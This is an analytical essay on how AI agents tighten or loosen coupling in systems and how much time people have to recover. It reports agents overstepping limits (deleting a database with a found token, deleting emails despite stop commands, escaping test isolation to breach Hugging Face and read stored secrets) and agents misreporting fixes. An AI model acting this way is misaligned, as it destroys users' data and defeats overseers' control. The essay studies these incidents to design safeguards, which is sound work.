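People also tend to learn what an agent did indirectly, by reading its own account of its work. This account can mislead them, as the valve's indicator light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. An agent can report that it has fixed a fault when it has only removed the error message. A log of every action is more direct evidence, but it may be too long for anyone to read in time.

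Aviation has a longer record of automated systems affecting one another. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Sometimes one automated system compensated for another's fault and moved the aircraft into an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Hidden connections could also make backups fail together.

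In the re-analysis, misbehaving automation could speed up events, sometimes during busy phases of flight, when crews had less time for diagnosis than they expected. Changes in who or what controlled the aircraft could be hard to see, which led to large and late handovers. The cases involve conventional flight automation, and investigators chose them because something had gone wrong, so they show what can happen when automated systems interact but not how often. The crews played a central part in resolving the trouble by switching systems off or changing how they worked together, and an organization that replaces such people with agents loses that source of recovery.

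### How errors pass between agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a single error spreads through teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. With each framework, they gave the agent that received the task a believable but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were arranged. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one step at a time. In a star, where a coordinator directs several workers, it jumped to all the workers once the coordinator accepted it. In a mesh, where the agents read one another's messages, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the error, even though some teams included a reviewer.

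How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two star frameworks, an error that started with the coordinator reached all the agents. An error that started with a worker reached only 16 percent of them in one framework and 10 percent in the other, because the coordinator usually did not pass it on.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those that epidemiologists use. Let s be the chance that an agent relies on the error at step t. Then:

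s (next step) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ)]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error, β is the chance that it picks up the error from one colleague who has it, and ∏ multiplies over all the colleagues whose messages it reads. For a mesh, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With those values, an agent has a 37 percent chance of accepting the error from one colleague and a 60 percent chance if two colleagues repeat it. The second message raises the chance of acceptance even if that colleague copied the claim from the first and so added no evidence.

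The error grows from a small start if β × ρ > δ, where ρ measures how strongly the links between agents feed back on one another. For two agents that read each other's messages, ρ is 1. The fitted β is about 15 times δ, so even a pair would be far above the threshold. However, in a strictly one-way chain ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, even though an error can still travel from one end to the other.

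These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. Xie and colleagues put the error in the agent's system-level instructions, which developers train models to follow. In a separate experiment, they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and in most combinations of framework and task it reached the final product in at most about 12 percent of runs. The same claim spread far more often when they presented it as company policy or a security fix. Agents apparently ignore many errors but are more likely to accept those that seem to come from an authority.

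Delay also made correction harder. When Xie and colleagues stepped in at the second message step, the team had produced one round of work based on the error. By the sixth step, it had produced almost four. The time needed to correct an error in a team of agents therefore grows while people decide what to do, because more work comes to depend on the error.

Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These numbers estimate the extra computing that coordination failures cause, not how much more often tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The 17.2 figure also does not measure errors passing from agent to agent, since the independent agents never communicated and a program joined their answers without comparing them.

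Results also varied widely around the average. On tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, a single agent succeeded 35 percent of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, so the team removed more errors than it added. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain how a team can amplify an error even when each agent weakens it. They ran the same task with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's output changed, and combined these measurements along the paths between agents. For a simple chain, they multiply the measurements, so if three agents each pass on 70 percent of an error, 34 percent (0.7³) reaches the end. But suppose the error enters two of these agents at once and the third combines their outputs. If the two effects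 add up, the third agent receives 1.4 times the original error and passes on 0.7 × 1.4, or 98 percent, of the original error. One more parallel agent would raise this to 147 percent.

Across several models, this method was fairly accurate at ranking the conditions by how much an error changed the output. Its rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a statistical prediction that ignored the individual agents. Yu and colleagues measured changes in what the agents wrote, not the chance that a task would fail. Their results do suggest that, before putting a team of agents into use, developers can find the points where it is most likely to spread errors.

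### Shared models and common-mode failure

Companies often use one AI agent to check another's work. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, much as a safety device and its backup can fail for the same reason.

Suppose an agent makes a certain kind of mistake in 10 percent of cases, and a checking agent overlooks it with the same probability. If β here stands for the share of failures that affect both agents, as it did for duplicate safety devices, the mistake gets through with probability:

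P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1, independent agents let through 1 percent. If half their failures have a shared cause, the figure rises to about 5 percent. If all do, it is 10 percent and the checker is useless. Telukunta and colleagues cite earlier reviews that call this "monoculture risk", but their own three studies address other questions. Estimates of β for the leading models would help companies judge how much a second agent adds. A checker from another developer may share fewer flaws with the first agent, although models trained on similar text could still have many in common.

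If a model provider has an outage, every agent that uses it stops at once. This may do little harm if staff can take over, but it is more serious if the company has redesigned the job around an agent's speed and no longer employs enough people to do it.

### Similar agents in financial markets

Shared models could tighten coupling without making any one agent faster. In a hypothetical financial market, 20 trading firms each use an agent that wrongly sells 1,000 contracts a minute on 5 percent of days, and there are waiting buy orders for 20,000 contracts. If the agents fail independently, an average of one firm a day makes this mistake, and one firm would take 20 minutes to use up the buy orders. The chance that ten or more firms make it on the same day is about one in 90 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the average is still one firm a day,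 but on one day in 20 all the firms sell at once and use up the buy orders in one minute.

Financial supervisors have described both parts of this problem. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed reliance on a few suppliers and greater correlation between markets among the main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying a shock. A flaw in a widely used model could also lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

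These were warnings about what could happen, and there was little sign at the time that autonomous AI was driving markets. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 percent of AI uses in UK finance involved fully autonomous decisions. In the same survey, three companies accounted for 44 percent of the outside model providers that firms named, so the conditions for a shared failure were developing before agents became common. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data.

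Two firms using similar or even identical models may make opposite trades if they give them different instructions, data and risk limits. Human traders also copy one another, and markets crashed together long before computers. AI would make this worse if it made traders' opinions less varied, and a regulator would need to compare their decisions to know whether that was happening.

### The case that agents loosen coupling

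In Perrow's tightly coupled systems, people have little chance to improvise a remedy. An AI agent that can read a manual, write a small program and try several tools may be able to find one, even where only fixed software ran before. Its designers have to give it enough safe options, but they do not have to foresee every fault.

Agents can also monitor a system continuously, without the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described in people. Even without permission to change anything, an agent that read the emails Knight Capital's staff overlooked might have raised the alarm well before the market opened.

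Agents may also help with diagnosis and repair. In Anthropic's data, 26 percent of Claude Code sessions involved fixing something broken, and another 17 percent involved operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it. Many people already use an agent for recovery. Yu and colleagues found that giving retrieved evidence to the agent their method had identified raised a team's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while the models had 16 percent more text to process. Part of that gain came from the evidence itself rather than from the choice of which agent received it.

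The strength of this case depends on who is using the agent. When a Claude Code session ran into trouble, people with expert knowledge of the task still achieved at least partial success about 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for novices. By a stricter measure that required firm evidence, such as passing tests, the figures were 15 and 4 percent. Claude made these judgements from transcripts. The figures suggest that agents help people recover, but people who understand the problem recover much more often. Woods likewise reported research in which AI assistance helped or harmed performance depending on how difficult the problem was, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint result.

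Agents also cannot speed up every part of recovery. Even with agents, people would still have had to repair many of the computers by hand after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

### When the net effect is looser coupling

An agent makes a system less tightly coupled if it increases the margin between available time and required time, including on days when the agent is wrong or unavailable. Suppose a company's database has an hour of storage left when the first warning appears. Staff need 15 minutes to notice the warning, 30 to find the cause and 10 to free some space, which leaves a margin of five minutes. An agent that notices the warning within a minute, finds the cause in 10, waits five for a person to confirm the plan and takes two to carry it out needs 18 minutes, which increases the margin to 42.

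If the company keeps that margin, the agent has loosened the system. But a manager might instead see 42 idle minutes and cut the spare storage until it lasts only 20. The agent would still finish with two minutes to spare, and the company would save money. If the agent failed, though, staff would need 55 minutes and have only 20, whereas before the cut they had enough time to do the work without it.

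The agent's actions must also be reversible, or it must stop before taking any that aren't. Bianchi and colleagues recommended a confirmation screen for this, and Anthropic's figures suggest that few actions would need one. The agent must not share the main weaknesses of the system it protects. A monitoring agent that needs a database to run can't help when that database fails, and AWS's engineers found the same problem with some of their ordinary repair tools.

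Many current uses of agents in programming probably meet these conditions, because developers keep old versions, test changes before release and can stop the work without losing much. Agents that move money, control equipment or deal with another company's agents often don't meet them. When such an agent replaces a person who used to pause and check, it tightens coupling even if it makes fewer mistakes.

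## How much time did people have when AI agents failed?

Public reports of harm caused by AI agents give some idea of how much time people get to respond. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents to find out what goes wrong between AI agents and the people who use or encounter them.

The team at Carnegie Mellon University began with 3,754 records from two public collections of press reports, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They discarded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm did not arise between the agent and people.

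Wang and colleagues then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They also separated low autonomy, where the user took part in each step, from high autonomy, where the agent led the work while people delegated it, approved proposals or watched. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed, especially about autonomy.

The study defines agents broadly. Its 453 low-autonomy incidents include chatbots that gave false information and a voice assistant that played loud music at 2 a.m. The systems in the 242 high-autonomy incidents are closer to what people usually mean by an AI agent, although one of these incidents is a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

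Four of the 12 kinds of failure concern recovery. An incident can count in more than one row.

| How recovery failed | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, without success | 25 | 17 |
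| The people affected could not undo the harm or get it put right | 22 | 20 |

Undetected errors by AI systems with little autonomy were usually in documents or answers that looked correct, such as a consultancy's report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Highly autonomous agents could put undetected errors into working systems. An agent made by Lovable, a website-building company, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the fault.

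The largest contrast is in the second row of the table, which shows that people had no time to intervene in 22 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 percent of the others. One would expect this if agents complete more work between human decisions. But Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what is in the public record and don't measure how often agents fail, and they draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

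Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The record is also selective, since severe cases attract journalists and companies rarely publicize failures they catch themselves. Suppose agents mistakenly delete something 1,000 times and people restore it 950 times. If journalists report half of the 50 permanent losses but only one in 100 of the recoveries, the record will contain 25 permanent losses and about 10 recoveries. About 70 percent of the reported deletions would be permanent, although the true figure is 5 percent.

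Differences in the age of the technology also complicate the comparison between low and high autonomy, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones mostly come from the later years. Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share applies to all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents.

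Neither collection records how many actions separated the last human decision from the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result. Individual cases provide more of this detail.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its main database in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that Cursor, a coding agent, had deleted it in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

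Railway, which hosted the database, published its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion command. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

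Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo such a mistake if they deleted stored data through its dashboard, the website where they manage their systems. A program that sent the same command through Railway's programming interface deleted the data immediately. Deletion through the programming interface was therefore tightly coupled, because it lacked the delay that made dashboard deletions loosely coupled. Immediate deletion may have suited scripts that engineers had written for a known purpose, but an agent chooses its commands as it works.

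The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, and Railway's first messages suggested that it could not recover anything. But Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, and it eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

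PocketOS was probably without its data for longer than the 30 hours of disruption that Leib describes. Crane had already described a 30-hour timeline in his post of 25 April, two days before he announced the recovery.

The nine-second figure, the disruption to the business and the agent's reported admission that it had broken its instructions all come from Crane's account. Railway confirms the command, the token, the immediate deletion and the recovery. Both companies had interests to protect. Crane's post blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway's article promotes its own tools for agents.

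Wang and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of a failure that left no time to intervene. It is hard to see how anyone could have stopped the command, but available time also includes the time people have to undo the harm. PocketOS had days to do that because Railway had kept copies for other purposes.

Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files, but it deleted an entire section of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues report that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

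Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now delays deleting backups too. Under these rules, PocketOS could have restored its database as soon as it noticed the loss. Abdelwahab writes that the problem cannot happen again, which seems reasonable for deletions as long as somebody notices within 48 hours. The delay would not help if an agent overwrote the records with wrong values.

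### Two weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of how well its models could attack computer systems. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and one another.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

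| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call team lets it continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts an internal service out of action; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and they repair it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
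| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July | A new alert goes off at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

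OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, or more than six weeks counting from the first observations in May. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also puts the warning signs weeks earlier. People had detected several parts of the problem, so the main failure was in understanding them and deciding what to do. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not know in early July how significant the messages between agents were, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

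The response on 19 July was much faster but still too slow to prevent further harm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. By 14:43, agents had obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including some for its security monitoring tool. Staff would have had to act within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert to protect those secrets. The alert initially showed only unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

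The number of agents made the activity harder to follow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They did not examine how OpenAI discovered or handled the incident, so the times in the table depend largely on the company's own account.

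At Hugging Face, too, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. If a person took one minute to assess each of that day's actions, they would need 128 hours.

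Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained material from the attack. AI shortened the time people needed to understand the attack only after staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

The intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if a problem remains unresolved. A faster alert alone would probably have made little difference in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. An automatic pause might have helped if nobody had marked the problem as resolved.

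### Why reports give different dates for the attack

Accounts of how long the Hugging Face attack lasted range from two and a half to six days, mainly because they cover different periods.

The shortest figure is Hugging Face's estimate that agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own systems, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The actions recovered in that timeline span almost four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and include preparations on other companies' computers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

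The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* says the attack lasted six days. That matches the six calendar days, 8 to 13 July, over which Wijk and colleagues tracked the agents' messages. But the agents spent much of the first three days on other plans, so the attack itself was shorter.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Wall Street Journal report, counts ten days from the break-in on 11 July to about the time of OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. OpenAI says it realized what had happened on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. By this account, nearly all of the delay passed before OpenAI knew, although the headline could suggest that it knew all along and kept quiet.

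The companies were in contact before then. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first message to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, while OpenAI's written report gives 17 July. OpenAI wrote as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

It is less certain when Hugging Face detected the attack. The Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July at the earliest. Both could be true if the first alarms went off on Saturday 11 July and staff recognized a serious intrusion on Monday 13 July.

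### The agent that ignored a stop command

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, noticed her agent's mistake as it happened but could not stop it from her phone. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a computer in her home, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it began deleting messages.

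Yue posted screenshots of herself ordering the agent to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb." The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended the program there. This account relies on Yue's own posts, but she had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

The amount of damage depended on how long it took to find a stop that worked:

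emails lost = deletions per second × seconds until the agent stops

If the agent deleted two emails a second, for example, it would have deleted 200 in 100 seconds. A stop button that worked within 10 seconds would have limited the loss to 20. Each failed command from the phone used up time that Yue could have spent going to the computer.

Wang and colleagues explain that a rule typed into an agent's instructions is only a request, which the agent may weigh against its other instructions. Yue's original rule and her later commands depended on the agent following them, but ending the program did not. The same weakness appeared in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a business's live database although its user had told it to make no changes.

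People had trouble stopping automated systems before current AI agents existed. Wang and colleagues include a case in which an Australian telecommunications company's automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The AI Incident Database dates the case to 2018. Stopping the system would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

The weeks of good results on the test inbox may have made the agent seem safer than it was. It could follow the rule under those conditions, but Yue could learn little from that about what it would do in a larger inbox. During those weeks, she also had no occasion to discover that she could not stop it from her phone.

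### Amazon's bypassed approval

Approval by a second person can provide time to catch a mistake before it takes effect. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly acted without that approval. Engineers had allowed it to change a system used by customers, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard.

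According to Wang and colleagues, two people normally had to approve changes to live systems. Kiro had the elevated permissions of the engineer who had given it the task, so it could make the change without a second person's approval.

Amazon disputes much of this story. It says that the cause was user error in configuring permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false".

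The Financial Times relied on unnamed Amazon employees, and Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells it. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because the agent chose the deletion but could carry it out only because its permissions were excessive. GeekWire presents the dispute as part of a wider question about who, or what, is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong.

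An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default. If so, the engineer had probably either changed that setting or approved the deletion. Neither would have involved a second person's independent judgement.

It is also unclear how strong the original two-person check was. Amazon says it added mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the incident. The earlier rule may not have covered this engineer's role, or the system may not have enforced it. If so, the check already had a gap, and Kiro did not have to bypass a working safeguard.

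### Could a person have done the same harm as fast?

Anyone with the PocketOS token could have sent the same command, and Railway would have deleted the database just as quickly. A person would probably have taken longer to find the token and write the command, and might well have used the dashboard, where the 48-hour delay applied. Abdelwahab argues that people also know why they are running a command and can tell a test system from a live one. This is usually true, though a tired engineer can also confuse the two systems.

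A human assistant could have selected 200 of Yue's emails and deleted them at least as fast as OpenClaw did, but would almost certainly have stopped when she objected. An ordinary program for deleting emails might also have ignored her messages, but few people would expect it to respond to a plea sent by phone. People give an agent instructions as they would a colleague, but if it ignores their objections, they may have to stop it as they would a program.

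In the Kiro case, Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent's speed made the outage worse. An engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a bug, or asked a colleague first, but the permissions did not require either.

Hugging Face is the clearest exception. One person could not have carried out 7,677 actions in a day by hand while sharing discoveries with hundreds of others, although one person could have exploited the same weaknesses. Several of those weaknesses, noze points out, were ordinary configuration errors. A large team of skilled attackers with their own software might have managed it, but the agents did it during a test, without anyone assembling a team or ordering the attack.

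In the other three cases, agents may affect how often such harm happens more than how fast it happens. Suppose an engineer makes 20 risky changes a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something. The company then uses agents that are ten times as reliable but make 2,000 such changes a month. The expected rate of destructive mistakes rises tenfold, from about one every 42 years to one every four. To make this comparison for real agents, a company would need to count its uneventful changes as well as its accidents, but incident collections record only the accidents.

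## Can recovery time be designed back in, and at what cost?

A low error rate does not protect a company whose agents make thousands of changes. The company also has to limit the damage a mistake can do before somebody stops it. Imagine that a company's agents start writing wrong values into customer records at 600 records a minute. Staff notice after 20 minutes and take another 5 to halt the agents:

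wrong records = changes per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to halt) = 600 × (20 + 5) = 15,000

| Safeguard | Wrong records when the agents stop | What staff can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | Find and correct each one |
| A stop that takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 12,600 | Find and correct each one |
| A limit of 60 changes a minute | 1,500 | Find and correct each one |
| An automatic halt after 1,000 unreviewed changes | 1,000 | Find and correct each one |
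| A 48-hour undo | 15,000 | Reverse them all within two days, unless they have already affected others |

The figure for the rate limit assumes that staff still notice the error after 20 minutes. If they learn of it from customers' complaints, the delay may depend on how many records are wrong. Suppose complaints begin at 12,000 wrong records. The slower agents take 200 minutes to reach that number, and have changed 12,300 records by the time staff halt them. A rate limit therefore works best with checks at fixed intervals, such as inspecting a few records every 20 minutes.

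### Holding actions back

A system can let an agent finish its work without letting the results take effect. File changes go into a copy, and emails wait in an outbox until a person or a program has checked them. This adds time for recovery before any harm occurs.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system of this kind that checks a whole task before it releases anything. This matters because ordinary steps can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent might read an error log that contains a secret key, summarize the log and send the summary to colleagues. In 45 risky tasks, an agent without safeguards completed the harmful action every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of failure that Cordon targets, so the result is weak evidence of how it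 would do in ordinary work.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a computer's files. Its system, YoloFS, saves a snapshot after each command and holds every change until the user accepts it. Agents that could see what their commands had changed reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

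Delay helps only if somebody can spot the error while the change is waiting. If the company held every record change for 30 minutes, staff who inspected the queue at minute 20 could cancel them all. But 15,000 wrong records would still take effect, half an hour later, if staff relied on complaints. A waiting change can also go out of date and then overwrite something newer, as the old address plan did at AWS.

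### What undo can restore

Undo gives users time to recover after an action has taken effect. Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports suggests how often agents' users lack it. Of the 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those 207 cases, where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved a permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm immediately, so earlier detection would often not have saved their files. The collection probably shares other incident collections' bias towards permanent losses.

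Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, because an outsider has already received it.

Restoring a backup can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and restoring the agent's starting copy erased the later change. Merging the versions kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to sort out overlapping edits. In the customer records, a full restore on the second day would erase two days of legitimate updates, so staff would need to reverse only the agents' changes.

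Designers also need to know in advance which actions people can reverse, and this is hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, he agreed with only 75. Where he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to reverse than the draft label indicated.

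When an action can't be undone, a company may be able to compensate for it, for example by refunding a mistaken charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that plan for this kind of recovery. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a list of an agent's actions so that another agent can undo them if they make a fault worse.

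### Limits, trials and automatic halts

A rate limit can be as simple as a counter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, limits each agent's spending and the number of changes it can make per period. The design also stops an agent automatically and calls a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, if the system repeatedly refuses its requests, or if a change does not improve the reading that prompted it. The last rule is useful because no one has to know what has gone wrong.

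When several agents work together, stopping the one in charge may leave the others running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinating agent pass a shutdown signal to its helpers, and that each helper also have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. For markets where many agents trade, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes first slowing the fastest agents or raising their transaction costs, and only later pausing all non-essential activity. The proposal includes no measurements, and trading halts have shown that a pause can change how people behave before it starts.

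A threshold also has to suit normal work. If an automatic halt stops the agents after 1,000 changes and a legitimate monthly job changes 50,000 records, staff will have to restart the job about 50 times. They will probably raise the threshold or switch off the halt.

Staged release limits damage by giving a new agent or update only a small share of the work at first. However, a small trial is likely to miss rare faults. If each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a fault, independently of the others, a trial of 100 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test results may no longer hold once the model, its instructions or its tools change. A company that often updates its agents may therefore have to repeat the trial many times.

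Some trials can take place in a simulation. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that tries an agent's repair on a simulated copy of a company's services, then applies the repair automatically if it is confident that the repair can be reversed, and otherwise asks a person. The system estimates the possible damage by adding up the affected services, weighted by their traffic and their chance of trouble. It counts only services within three links of the repaired one, because a pilot study found that effects further out made up less than 2 percent of the damage. This shortcut is sensible for ordinary faults, but an average can hide the rare failure that spreads much further, the kind Perrow worried about.

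### Keeping systems apart

Separating systems limits how far a mistake can spread, so people have less to understand and repair. Under the rules in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent can change a development system freely. On a staging system, where engineers test a release, it must notify staff of its changes. On the live system, it needs approval for changes and cannot delete anything at all.

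In the records example, the company could use ten agents that each change 60 records a minute, and let each one write only to its own region. If one agent went wrong, it would produce 1,500 wrong records in 25 minutes, all in one region. If the fault was in the instructions that all ten shared, there would still be 15,000 wrong records.

Separation makes agents less useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job, but agents' needs are hard to predict. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) sometimes blocked legitimate tests and software builds. The agent's software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

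### Do people check what they approve?

An agent that asks permission before each action can, in principle, wait as long as the person needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people use little of this time. Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the longer plans the agent proposed, which may mean that they read plans more closely than single commands.

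Anthropic also reports a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

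The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated checker. The checker blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review every request as well would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent.

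Better information helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asked to send the right auditor a file with an innocent name, but it had earlier copied the full invoices into that file.

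Volunteers who saw a conventional request approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions. A second group saw the user's original instruction and a sentence explaining what the action would do in combination with earlier steps, and approved 24 percent. Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 in the first group, and they refused 14 percent of the legitimate requests, compared with 8 percent. A third group saw the same facts as a list in time order and approved 32.5 percent of the unsafe actions. The study was too small to show whether the explanatory sentence worked better than the list.

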